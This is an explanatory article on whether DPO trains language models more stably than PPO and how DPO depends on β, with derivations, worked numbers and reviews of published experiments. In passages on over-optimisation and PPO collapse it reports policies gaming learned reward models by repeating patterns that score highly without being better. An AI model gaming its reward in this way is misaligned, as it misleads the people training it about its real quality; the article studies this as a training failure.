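# Whether DPO training is more stable than PPO, and how sensitive DPO is to β

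## How DPO and PPO train a model, and what "stable" can mean

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) are methods of training a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers apply them late in training, after the model has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text and, usually, to imitate example responses through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training is meant to teach the model which of two plausible answers people would rather have, because imitation does not teach this.

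PPO is a general reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017. OpenAI used a variant of it for ChatGPT, according to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In May 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues) proposed DPO, which replaces the reinforcement learning with a single classification loss. The paper called DPO stable and the older procedure "complex and often unstable". Whether that is right depends on what each method does at each step and on what "stable" means.

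### Preference pairs and the shared objective

Training starts with preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, one that a judge chose (y_w, for "winner") and one that the judge rejected (y_l, for "loser"). The judge may be a person or another AI model.

Learning from such pairs requires an assumption about where the judgments come from. Both methods normally rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a hidden numerical reward r(x, y) and makes the judge's choice depend only on the difference between two rewards:

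P(judge prefers y_w to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of about 2.9 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

The goal of training is then to find the model that maximises

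average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference model π_ref is a frozen model, usually the SFT model from which training started. The KL divergence measures how far the policy is from the reference model. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

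### One step of PPO

Before running PPO, developers train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number as the reward. They train it by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the preference pairs, then freeze it and start the reinforcement-learning loop.

Each PPO step starts with the policy generating responses to a batch of prompts. These data are on-policy, meaning they come from the current version of the model being trained. The reward model scores each finished response, and the reference model computes the probability of the response's tokens (the words and word fragments in which a language model writes). The training code then subtracts a KL penalty, β × log(π/π_ref), from the reward at every token. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) places this subtraction before any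 further calculation, so the rest of the step uses a reward that already includes the penalty.

One score for a response of several hundred tokens says little about which tokens helped. PPO therefore trains a value network, also called the critic, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between what happened and what the critic predicted is the advantage. In its simplest form, for token t,

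δ_t = r_t + V(after the token) − V(before the token)

If the critic predicted 2.0 before a token and 2.6 after it, and the token itself brought no reward or penalty, then δ is +0.6 and training makes that token more likely. In practice, PPO adds up the δ values of this token and later ones, with weights set by a parameter λ. At λ = 0, the estimate relies on the critic's next prediction, which is steady but wrong wherever the critic is wrong. Raising λ to 1 makes the estimate rely on the actual outcome instead, which is unbiased but noisy.

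The policy update follows. PPO usually takes several gradient steps on one batch, so the policy moves away from the version that wrote the responses. For each token the code computes the ratio ρ between its probability now and its probability when the old policy sampled it, and PPO maximises

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the advantage. With ε = 0.1, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once it has become 10% more likely than it was at sampling, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it has become 10% less likely. Without that limit, Lambert explains, the ratio can stray far from 1 and produce destructively large updates. The value network meanwhile learns by squared error from the returns the batch produced. Then the policy writes fresh responses and the cycle repeats.

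Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but they measure from different places. Clipping compares the policy with its own recent past, which moves along with it. The penalty compares it with the reference model, which never moves. A long series of small clipped steps can still carry a policy a great distance, and only β charges for the total. (A variant called PPO-Penalty, described in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), replaces clipping with a penalty on the distance between successive policies and also writes its coefficient as β. That is a different quantity from the β discussed here.)

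PPO holds four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. The technical report *Baichuan 2* (2023) lists these four for two Chinese chat models. It also reports a clip range of 0.1, a β that fell from 0.2 to 0.005, and 20 steps of training the value network before the policy. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the memory requirement at nearly four times that of the policy alone. This figure assumes that the four models are similar in size, but they sometimes differ. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's early work used one reward model of 6 billion parameters for policies of every size. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a later method common in training on mathematics and code, drops the value network and compares each response with others to the same prompt.

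### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the same objective, but Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this objective has a closed-form solution. They derive the DPO loss from that solution in three steps.

The opening move is the closed-form optimum. For any reward r, the policy that maximises reward minus β times KL is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy is the reference model with every response reweighted by its reward, and a smaller β makes the reweighting more extreme. To prove this, rewrite the objective as −β times the KL divergence between π and the reweighted distribution, plus a term that does not involve π. The objective is therefore highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens exactly when the two distributions are the same. The formula can't be used directly because Z(x), the partition function, is a sum over every possible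 response to the prompt, which is infeasible to compute for a language model.

Next comes a rearrangement. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β × log Z(x)

so the reward of a response is β times a log-ratio, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone.

Finally, the partition function cancels. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both. Putting the trainable policy in place of the unknown π* leaves

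loss = −log σ( βΔ ), where Δ = log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

The margin Δ is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the policy, minus the same difference under the reference model. DPO minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs, much as one would train any classifier.

A DPO training step needs only the probabilities of two existing texts under the model being trained and a reference model. It doesn't use a reward model or a value network, or generate any text. Since the reference model never changes, developers can compute its probabilities once, ahead of time. This cuts peak memory by about half, according to Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

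The derivation shows that DPO and PPO arrive at the same policy if the Bradley–Terry model describes the judgments, the pairs cover the relevant responses well enough, and training reaches the optimum. But PPO learns from responses the policy has just generated, while standard DPO learns from offline data, a fixed set of pairs that another model may have generated months earlier.

### The margin and its target value

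Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response in a pair by 3 relative to the reference model and lowered that of the rejected response by 7. The chosen response is now about 20 times as likely as before, the rejected one is about 1,100 times less likely, and Δ = 3 − (−7) = 10. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so Δ was 0 and the loss was log 2, or 0.693, for any β. With β = 0.1, βΔ is now 1 and the loss has fallen to 0.313. With β = 0.01, the same policy would have a loss of 0.644.

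How large should the margin become? Imagine that many judges compare the same two responses and a share p of them prefers y_w. The average loss is then

−p × log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) × log σ(−βΔ)

and its slope with respect to Δ is β × (σ(βΔ) − p). The slope is zero when σ(βΔ) = p, that is, when

Δ = logit(p) / β, where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, lists the same gradient for conservative DPO, a variant that treats each label as wrong with a fixed probability 1 − p. The targets grow quickly as agreement rises or β falls:

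| Share preferring the chosen response (p) | Target Δ at β = 0.1 | Target Δ at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 41 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 139 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 294 |

The margin is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. A margin of 29 nats multiplies the relative odds of the two responses by several trillion, but log-probabilities add up over tokens. If the change is spread evenly over two responses of 200 tokens each, each token becomes only about 8% more or less likely. The 294 nats at β = 0.01 would require each token's probability to roughly double or halve, which would produce a very different model.

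In real data, agreement is often well below 95%. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on training with noisy preferences, cites studies that found 20–40% of preferences to be wrong or ambiguous. Many datasets also contain each pair only once, with one label. In such a dataset, p is 1 for every pair, so logit(p) is infinite and the loss on each pair keeps falling as the margin widens. Only conflicting evidence from similar pairs, or the end of training, keeps Δ finite. Even when the target is finite, a run may not reach it, because β also scales the size of each update.

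### β and sampling temperature

Rafailov and colleagues call β a "temperature" in their published code, and the name is still used. It comes from physics, where temperature appears in the same position as β in exp(r/β). It is easily confused with sampling temperature, which controls randomness when a trained model generates text. Generation software divides the model's scores for each possible next token by the sampling temperature before converting them to probabilities. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, while at 1 it samples from its learned probabilities unchanged.

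A user can change the sampling temperature from one question to the next, but changing β requires a new training run. PPO uses both during training because it generates text as it trains. For example, the experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a sampling temperature of 0.7 and a β of 0.05. In standard DPO, sampling temperature matters only when someone tests the trained model. The original DPO paper's finding that DPO is "more robust" to temperature than PPO is about sampling temperature and is not evidence about β.

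### Five meanings of "stable"

The literature has no settled definition of stability. Rafailov and colleagues apply the word to DPO as a whole, to the noisy gradients of methods with a critic, and to a win rate that holds up during training. In *Lecture 6* of an online course, Lambert calls DPO and related methods "more stable" than reinforcement learning without saying in what respect. The word refers to at least five properties, and a method can have some of them without the others.

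The simplest sense of "stable" is that the training run does not diverge. A single run is enough to reveal divergence, either in the logs, as a loss or KL divergence that shoots upward, or in the output, as gibberish. Rafailov and colleagues saw this with a simpler method that lowers the probability of rejected responses without DPO's weighting of pairs. Its summaries of forum posts degenerated into the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

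Stability can also mean that results vary little between random seeds. The seed determines, for example, the order of the data and, in PPO, which responses the policy samples. Measuring this variation takes several runs that differ only in seed, which is expensive, and researchers often skip it. Kruzhilov used four or five seeds in the main experiments and reports the spread. The original DPO paper's sweep of 22 runs changed a setting from run to run and varied the seed only for a supervised baseline.

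"Stable" can also mean that results vary little with settings such as β, the learning rate or the batch size. A method with few settings can still be very sensitive to one of them. DPO has far fewer settings than PPO, which adds the clip range, λ and everything to do with the critic. By Lambert's account, it still took people from May until about the fall of 2023 to find data and settings that worked for DPO, in particular surprisingly low learning rates.

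"Stable" can also mean that quality does not fall with longer training. Over-optimisation happens when the training signal keeps improving while true quality declines. Wang and colleagues describe how Anthropic tested for it in PPO-style training. Researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised the policy against only one of the models. The two models' scores agreed early on but diverged at high rewards, a problem that the training reward alone would not reveal. DPO has no separate reward model to check in this way, and Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a slight late dip in their dialogue results was over-optimisation.

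The last meaning of "stable" is that results hold up when the data is imperfect, whether because labels are wrong, the choice between responses is close, or the responses are unlike anything the policy would write. Researchers usually test robustness to wrong labels by flipping some on purpose and measuring how fast quality drops. Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* analyses DPO and several related losses mathematically over a limited number of training steps, as in practice, whereas earlier analyses assumed that training runs to convergence. Random errors shrink the target margin. If 95% of judges prefer one response and a tenth of the labels are then flipped at random, the apparent agreement drops to 86%, and at β = 0.1 the formula gives a target margin of 18 nats instead of 29. Systematic errors are worse. If the judges consistently favour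 the wrong response, the target margin has the wrong sign, and the loss falls just as smoothly as the policy moves towards it.

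## The case that DPO is more stable than PPO

Rafailov and colleagues based their case for DPO on the parts of PPO it leaves out. DPO trains on a fixed dataset with a classification loss, without sampling or a value network. Each of these differences removes a way a PPO run can fail.

In PPO, the policy generates its own training data, so an update that makes its responses worse also makes the next batch worse. The critic then has to learn from responses unlike those it saw before. DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so a bad update can't make the data for the next one worse.

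The classification loss also limits how hard any one pair can push the model. Its gradient for a single pair is

−β × σ(−βΔ) × [ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. A training step moves against this gradient, which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−βΔ) always lies between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, approaches 1 for a pair that the policy ranks badly wrong, and falls to about 0.05 once βΔ reaches 3, so pairs that the model has already learned almost stop contributing. PPO multiplies its updates by the advantage instead, which has no ceiling unless developers add one. The simpler method whose summaries ended in a string of repeated words lacked this factor, and Rafailov and colleagues take its collapse as a sign that the weighting matters.

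Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, so it gives up none of the rewards that a separate network could learn. The proof treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone, because they then lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β × log(π/π_ref), provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. The proof does not establish whether training finds the right reward.

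### The argument about variance

Rafailov and colleagues also offer a diagnosis of why actor-critic methods can be unstable. These methods, which include PPO, train a policy (the actor) together with a critic. The diagnosis starts from the closed-form optimal policy π*. Training could aim to bring π as close as possible to π* by minimising KL(π ‖ π*). Substituting the formula for π* and multiplying by −β turns this into maximising the average, over the policy's own responses, of

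r(x, y) − β log Z(x) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The reward and the KL penalty already appear in the shared objective, but the middle term, β log Z(x), is new. It acts as a soft value function, a kind of average of the reward over the reference model's responses, weighted towards the highest-reward ones. It is close to the plain average when β is large and close to the highest available reward when β is small.

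This term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, but it does affect how noisy the updates are. Policy-gradient methods sample a response and change its log-probability in proportion to its reward. Suppose the policy chooses with equal probability between two responses, with rewards of 8.1 and 7.9, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of the better one. The gradient estimate is +4.05 when the policy samples the better response and −3.95 when it samples the worse one. The average is +0.05, which has the right sign, but each estimate is about 80 times as large as the average and half of them have the wrong sign. Subtracting 8 from both rewards makes the estimate +0.05 for either response. Subtracting the soft value, which is 8.04 at β = 0.1, is nearly as good, giving about +0.03 for the better response and +0.07 for the worse one.

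PPO can estimate this baseline with a learned value function (the critic), but Rafailov and colleagues point out that such a function "can also be difficult to optimize". Some earlier work instead subtracted the reward of a human-written response to the same prompt, which amounts to estimating an average from one example. DPO needs no baseline because the prompt-dependent term cancels when the loss compares two responses.

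This argument is sound as an account of variance, and noisy updates are a plausible cause of both divergence and differences between seeds. But PPO's critic exists to supply the missing baseline, so the argument applies only when the critic is poor. Rafailov and colleagues did not measure the critic's error or the gradient's variance in any of their runs. The argument also doesn't extend to all reinforcement learning, since GRPO has no critic, and it has no bearing on whether quality falls during a long training run or how a method copes with wrong labels.

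### Film reviews

The most controlled experiment used GPT-2-large, a small language model, to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on IMDb reviews. They then sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 short openings and ranked them with an existing sentiment classifier, which gave six preference pairs per opening. Because the classifier defined the true reward, they could measure that reward for every model they trained, which is impossible with human preferences.

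The 22 runs covered several methods, with different limits on how far the model could move from the reference model. For DPO, β was 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5. For PPO, the target KL divergence was 3, 6, 9 or 12. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured average reward and KL divergence from the reference model, and they plotted reward against KL divergence. The upper edge of such a plot is called a frontier, and it shows the highest reward a method reaches at each KL divergence.

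DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model. It even beat a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores. That version had no reward-model error, so it must have fallen short because of the reinforcement learning or its settings. Rafailov and colleagues had normalised PPO's rewards and tuned its settings to improve performance.

This is good evidence that DPO optimised the shared objective more efficiently on this task, but a method can be inefficient and still be stable. The experiment's most relevant result on stability is that DPO produced usable models over a hundredfold range of β, which is evidence against divergence. That result does not show that β hardly matters. Runs at β = 5 and β = 0.05 can both lie on the frontier even if the first has barely moved from the reference model and the second has moved a long way, and a developer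 who picks one β gets only one of those points.

The conditions also favoured DPO. The pairs came from the model that DPO then trained, so the offline data initially matched the policy closely. The same classifier labelled the pairs and graded the results, so every label was correct by the test's standard.

### Summaries of forum posts and news

The next experiment used human preferences to train models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Both methods started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. Rafailov and colleagues then tested the same trained models on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, which neither had seen in preference training.

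| Test | Sampling temperature | DPO win rate | PPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0 | about 61% | 57% |
| News articles | 0 | 36% | 26% |
| News articles | 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

On Reddit posts, the gap is four points and depends partly on how the researchers worded the question to GPT-4. They tried a simple prompt and one that also asked for conciseness, and compared the results of both with the judgments of 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students. When DPO at a temperature of 0.25 was compared directly with PPO at 0, people preferred the DPO summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time with the concise prompt but only 47% with the simple one, which would put PPO ahead. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because it came closer to the volunteers' judgments. The human figure comes from 272 judgments, so its margin of error is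 about six points or more. DPO was probably modestly better here.

On news articles DPO's lead was larger, although both models usually lost to the human-written summaries. This result concerns robustness to unfamiliar prompts, which matters in practice but is different from robustness to bad preference data. Rafailov and colleagues call it only "initial evidence".

The finding most closely related to stability is about sampling temperature. When Reddit summaries were generated at temperatures from 0 to 1, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J at high temperatures, while DPO's fell much less. Human judges also preferred PPO's summaries at temperature 1 to its summaries at temperature 0 only 17% of the time.

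High temperatures make unlikely tokens more probable, so the result suggests that PPO left more probability on poor continuations than DPO did. This is an advantage of DPO for anyone who wants varied output. But the result describes finished models and doesn't show how training responds to β, the learning rate or the seed. Users of a PPO model can also avoid the problem by lowering the temperature.

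### Dialogue

For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses, one labeled as preferred by a person. No standard SFT model existed for this task, so they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open base model, on the preferred responses and then applied DPO. GPT-4 compared the model's outputs with the preferred responses in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on those preferred responses.

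This comparison largely leaves out PPO. Instead of training their own PPO model, the researchers tried one that an outside group had trained on the same dataset, but they could not find a prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. As a stand-in for PPO, they used "best of 128", in which a model writes 128 responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. DPO did about as well or better. The outside model's failure fits PPO's reputation for being hard to run, but this was a single model trained with another group's settings, and it may have failed for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

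The dialogue experiment includes a curve of win rate over training. DPO reached its best level quickly and stayed fairly steady at several sampling temperatures, apart from the slight late dip that the researchers could not explain. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that DPO's quality holds up with longer training, but there is no PPO curve to show whether it lasts longer than PPO's.

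### Seeds, labels and the choice of β

The results of these experiments don't include how much DPO or PPO varies between seeds. The four-point gap on Reddit summaries is between one DPO model and one PPO model, and the paper doesn't show how much either figure would change in a second run. DPO may give more repeatable results than PPO, but in 2023 that claim rested on the theoretical argument about variance.

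Rafailov and colleagues did not test robustness to wrong labels either. The human preferences in the Reddit and dialogue datasets surely contain mistakes, so DPO can evidently learn from ordinary human data. But the researchers did not vary the number of mistakes, so we can't tell from their results how quickly DPO gets worse as mistakes increase.

Rafailov and colleagues write that DPO did well with "almost no tuning of hyperparameters". They also say they "did not meaningfully tune" β for the Reddit summarization task, so DPO's results there might understate its potential. Their default settings were a β of 0.1, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 1e-6, reached over 150 warm-up steps, but for the Reddit task they changed β to 0.5 and kept the other settings.

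The researchers don't explain this choice, although it makes a large difference. For a pair on which 80% of judges agree, the target margin is about 14 nats at β = 0.1 and only about 3 nats at β = 0.5. They may have made one informed guess, in which case their description is accurate, or they may have tried a few values. Either way, good results at one β per task show that DPO's inventors could easily find a workable value, but not that 0.1 would have worked as well on Reddit or 0.5 on dialogue.

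### How the claim spread

DPO did not become popular immediately. Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce reinforcement learning from human feedback with open-source tools, and most open models that people called "aligned" had only been through SFT. People wanted a simpler method, but a workable recipe came only in the autumn. Lambert co-authored both of the papers that made DPO popular, so this account is first-hand but not neutral.

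In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face built a chat model from the open model Mistral 7B. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 200,000 dialogues, then applied DPO using preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. The highest-rated response became the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one. They kept β at 0.1 and used a peak learning rate of 5e-7, half the rate in the original DPO paper and a fortieth of their SFT rate. A run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

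Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers in short conversations. Xwin-LM, a model of the same size that another team trained with PPO, scored 6.19. The two models differ in base model and data as well as algorithm, and Tunstall and colleagues did not run PPO themselves, so the gap can't be attributed to DPO.

In their experiments, the model ranked every training pair correctly after one pass of DPO, a clear sign of overfitting. Its benchmark scores did not suffer, and the best model came from three passes. But this held only when SFT had lasted a single pass. After longer SFT, further DPO training made the model worse. Skipping SFT altogether was worse still. The model struggled to learn the chat format and scored 4.76 on MT-Bench after one pass of DPO, compared with 7.00 when SFT came first.

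A month later, in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied Zephyr's recipe to Meta's open Llama 2 models to produce Tülu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The largest took about seven days to train. The researchers had not expected settings from a 7-billion-parameter model to carry over, but the settings worked at all three sizes. The researchers concluded that "DPO training is stable at large scales".

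Here "stable" means that training ran without trouble and the models improved. On AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares answers with those of an older model, the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 86.6% to 95.1%. Its scores for knowledge, reasoning and code changed little. But its score on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, fell from 53.6 to 35.8, so a run can seriously damage one ability without diverging. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the mostly English training data caused the drop, and they suggest adding other languages.

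Tülu 2 is the best early evidence that DPO's settings transfer, since one recipe worked on two families of models and over a tenfold range of sizes. But DPO may be sensitive to the learning rate, since Ivison and colleagues describe the low rate as "required for stable and effective DPO training". They published no results at higher rates, so it is unclear how much a higher rate would hurt training. Still, "almost no tuning" is a better description of DPO after the community had found a recipe than in the months before. Ivison and colleagues left a comparison with PPO at this scale to future work.

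Lambert takes a similar middle position on β. He finds it easier in many ways to tune in DPO than in online reinforcement learning, though the best value still depends on the model and the data. He also lists later models trained with DPO or its variants, including Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B. These successes make it hard to argue that DPO is fragile. They are weaker evidence that it is more stable than PPO, because teams publish the models that worked and seldom the runs that failed. Low cost and simple code would also explain DPO's popularity, even if both methods were equally stable.

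### The claim in later papers

The claim is now standard in paper introductions. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO simplifies implementation "while improving training stability". Their own experiments compare DPO with eight related methods on four starting models, but not with PPO. DPO raised the average score on six benchmarks for instruction following, reasoning and knowledge for the two models that had only had basic SFT, from 25.4 to 26.8 and from 31.9 to 33.9. It slightly lowered the average for the other two, which their developers had already tuned more thoroughly, from 34.9 to 34.2 and from 38.6 to 38.2. These scores give some evidence of DPO's benefits, but they don't measure its stability relative to PPO.

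In a lecture that refers to work from 2026, Lambert says DPO is more stable but has a slightly lower performance ceiling, which he attributes to the limited coverage of a fixed dataset. He, too, gives no new measurements of stability.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, call DPO "often more stable to train" than conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they also try to fix an instability in iterative DPO. In this variant, the model writes new responses after each round, a reward model sorts them into new pairs, and the latest policy becomes the next reference model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 for three rounds, with β at 0.1 and a learning rate of 5e-7, and deliberately flipped a tenth of the labels. The win rate over the SFT model peaked in the second round and fell in the third. Fu and Xue attribute the decline to errors that pass from each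 round to the next through the reference model. Standard DPO avoids this problem because its reference model stays fixed. They did not run PPO on the same task, so the experiment can't show whether PPO would have been more stable.

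## The case that PPO is stable when it is implemented well

Researchers who defend PPO accept that many of its runs fail, but argue that the failures have identifiable causes, mostly in the code and settings around the algorithm, and that PPO trains reliably once developers correct them. If they are right, some of the comparisons that favoured DPO may have used a poor version of PPO.

### How PPO runs fail and what prevents it

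In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model with a plain version of PPO until training failed. The reward rose and the training loss settled, as they would in a successful run, but people and GPT-4 did not judge the higher-scoring responses to be better. The policy had learned to repeat patterns that the reward model scored highly.

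Other measurements did reveal the problem. As the run collapsed, the model's KL divergence from the SFT model climbed, its responses grew uniformly longer, and their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, so a fall suggests that the writing has become formulaic. Zheng and colleagues recommend watching these three quantities instead of the reward and the loss.

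Zheng and colleagues then tested possible fixes one by one. Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation made little difference. Subtracting the mean as well and cutting off extreme values kept the run steady for a while, but the warning signs still rose slowly. Training stayed stable only with a KL penalty at every token or a bonus for keeping the policy's choice of next token varied. They preferred the KL penalty because the bonus was very sensitive to its setting and to how they coded it. They used a KL coefficient of 0.05. Anthropic had earlier found that the penalty had little effect, but used a coefficient of 0.001, which may explain the disagreement.

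"Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I: PPO" proposes a recipe called PPO-max, which combines the KL penalty with normalised and clipped rewards, limits on gradient size, and a value network trained before the policy starts to change. Training ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. Human judges preferred the resulting model to its SFT version 62% of the time on English harmlessness prompts and preferred the SFT version 5% of the time; the rest were ties. The figures for helpfulness were 44% and 30%. The study doesn't include DPO, so it shows that PPO can be made stable but not that it is more stable than DPO.

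The value network can also destabilise a run. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues tried to speed up training by generating 512 responses at a time instead of 64, then updating the policy in chunks of 64. Most PPO code computes value predictions once for the whole batch, so the later chunks used predictions from an outdated network. Training became severely unstable, and the researchers found the value network was learning too slowly to supply reliable advantages. Recomputing the predictions before each chunk fixed this. The faster set-up cut training from 60 hours to 12, while the average benchmark score fell only from 61.7 to 61.1.

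Some failures begin before the optimisation does. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts and listed 25 details that a working system needs. Several are easy to miss:

- The reward model learns to score a summary only at the token that marks its end. If a summary runs out of space before that token, its score is meaningless, so the code gives it a fixed score of −1 instead.
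- Developers often use the end token to fill unused space in a batch as well. Training code ignores this filler, so the model never learns when to stop.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, gives the same text a different probability each time. This corrupts both the KL penalty and PPO's ratio ρ, so developers must turn it off.

None of these details appears in PPO's equations. A team that gets one wrong could easily blame the algorithm.

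### How much the details matter

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured the effect of three such details by adding them one at a time to a baseline PPO that used batches of 64 responses. For dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic conversations that Rafailov and colleagues had used, and graded the results with a separate reward model. For code, they trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The APPS scores below are the share of problems solved in at least one of five attempts.

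| Version | Dialogue score | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving-average reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Baseline PPO cut the SFT model's score on introductory coding problems by more than half, while the full version raised it by almost six points. In dialogue, the baseline achieved most of the full version's gain. A PPO implementation can therefore look sound on dialogue and still fail badly on code.

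Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch average from the advantages and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a program earns a reward of 10 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails, one program in ten passes, and the critic correctly predicts the average reward of 1. The raw advantages are then +9 for a pass and −1 for a fail. Normalisation turns them into +3 and −0.33, so the size of the update no longer depends on the scale of the reward.

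Larger batches help when success is rare. If 4% of programs pass, a batch of 64 contains two or three successes on average, and about one batch in 14 contains none. A batch of 512 contains about 20. In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues recommend batches of at least 512.

The last change slowly updates the reference model as a moving average of the policy's parameters. Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed reference model can hold the policy too close to the SFT model on hard tasks. But when the reference model moves, the KL penalty does less to limit how far the policy ends up from the SFT model. This is fairly safe when tests check each program, but riskier with a learned reward model, because the policy can exploit the reward model's errors as it moves away.

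The table shows that results for "PPO" can differ by more than 26 points on the same problems with the same starting model. Because the changes accumulate, it doesn't show what each would do alone.

### PPO against DPO in dialogue, safety and code

Xu and colleagues then compared their improved PPO with standard DPO and iterative DPO, which trains on new responses from the model. They tested safety on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. Their hardest coding test was CodeContests, a set of competition problems. For each problem, they sampled 1,000 programs from a model, ran them on the public tests, and submitted ten to the hidden tests.

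| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness, relative to a published model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS introductory, 7B model | 30.0% | – | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS introductory, 13B model | 33.7% | – | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| APPS introductory, 34B model | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
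| CodeContests, 34B model | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO's lead in dialogue is modest. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Human judges preferred PPO in 45% of comparisons and DPO in 29%. Iterative DPO closed about three-fifths of the gap in dialogue score, so much of PPO's advantage may come from newly generated responses and a reward model to judge them, both of which DPO can also use.

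Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but gave less helpful answers. The standard DPO result comes from filtered data, and the filtering had made the model safer but less helpful. The helpfulness gap therefore reflects the data filtering as well as the algorithm.

The code results favour PPO more clearly, though not in every case. On APPS, PPO did slightly worse than the SFT model at 7 billion parameters and did better only at larger sizes. The researchers did not run standard DPO on APPS because the dataset has no preference pairs. They trained iterative DPO on the model's own programs, using tests to sort them into correct and incorrect. When none of these programs was correct, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response.

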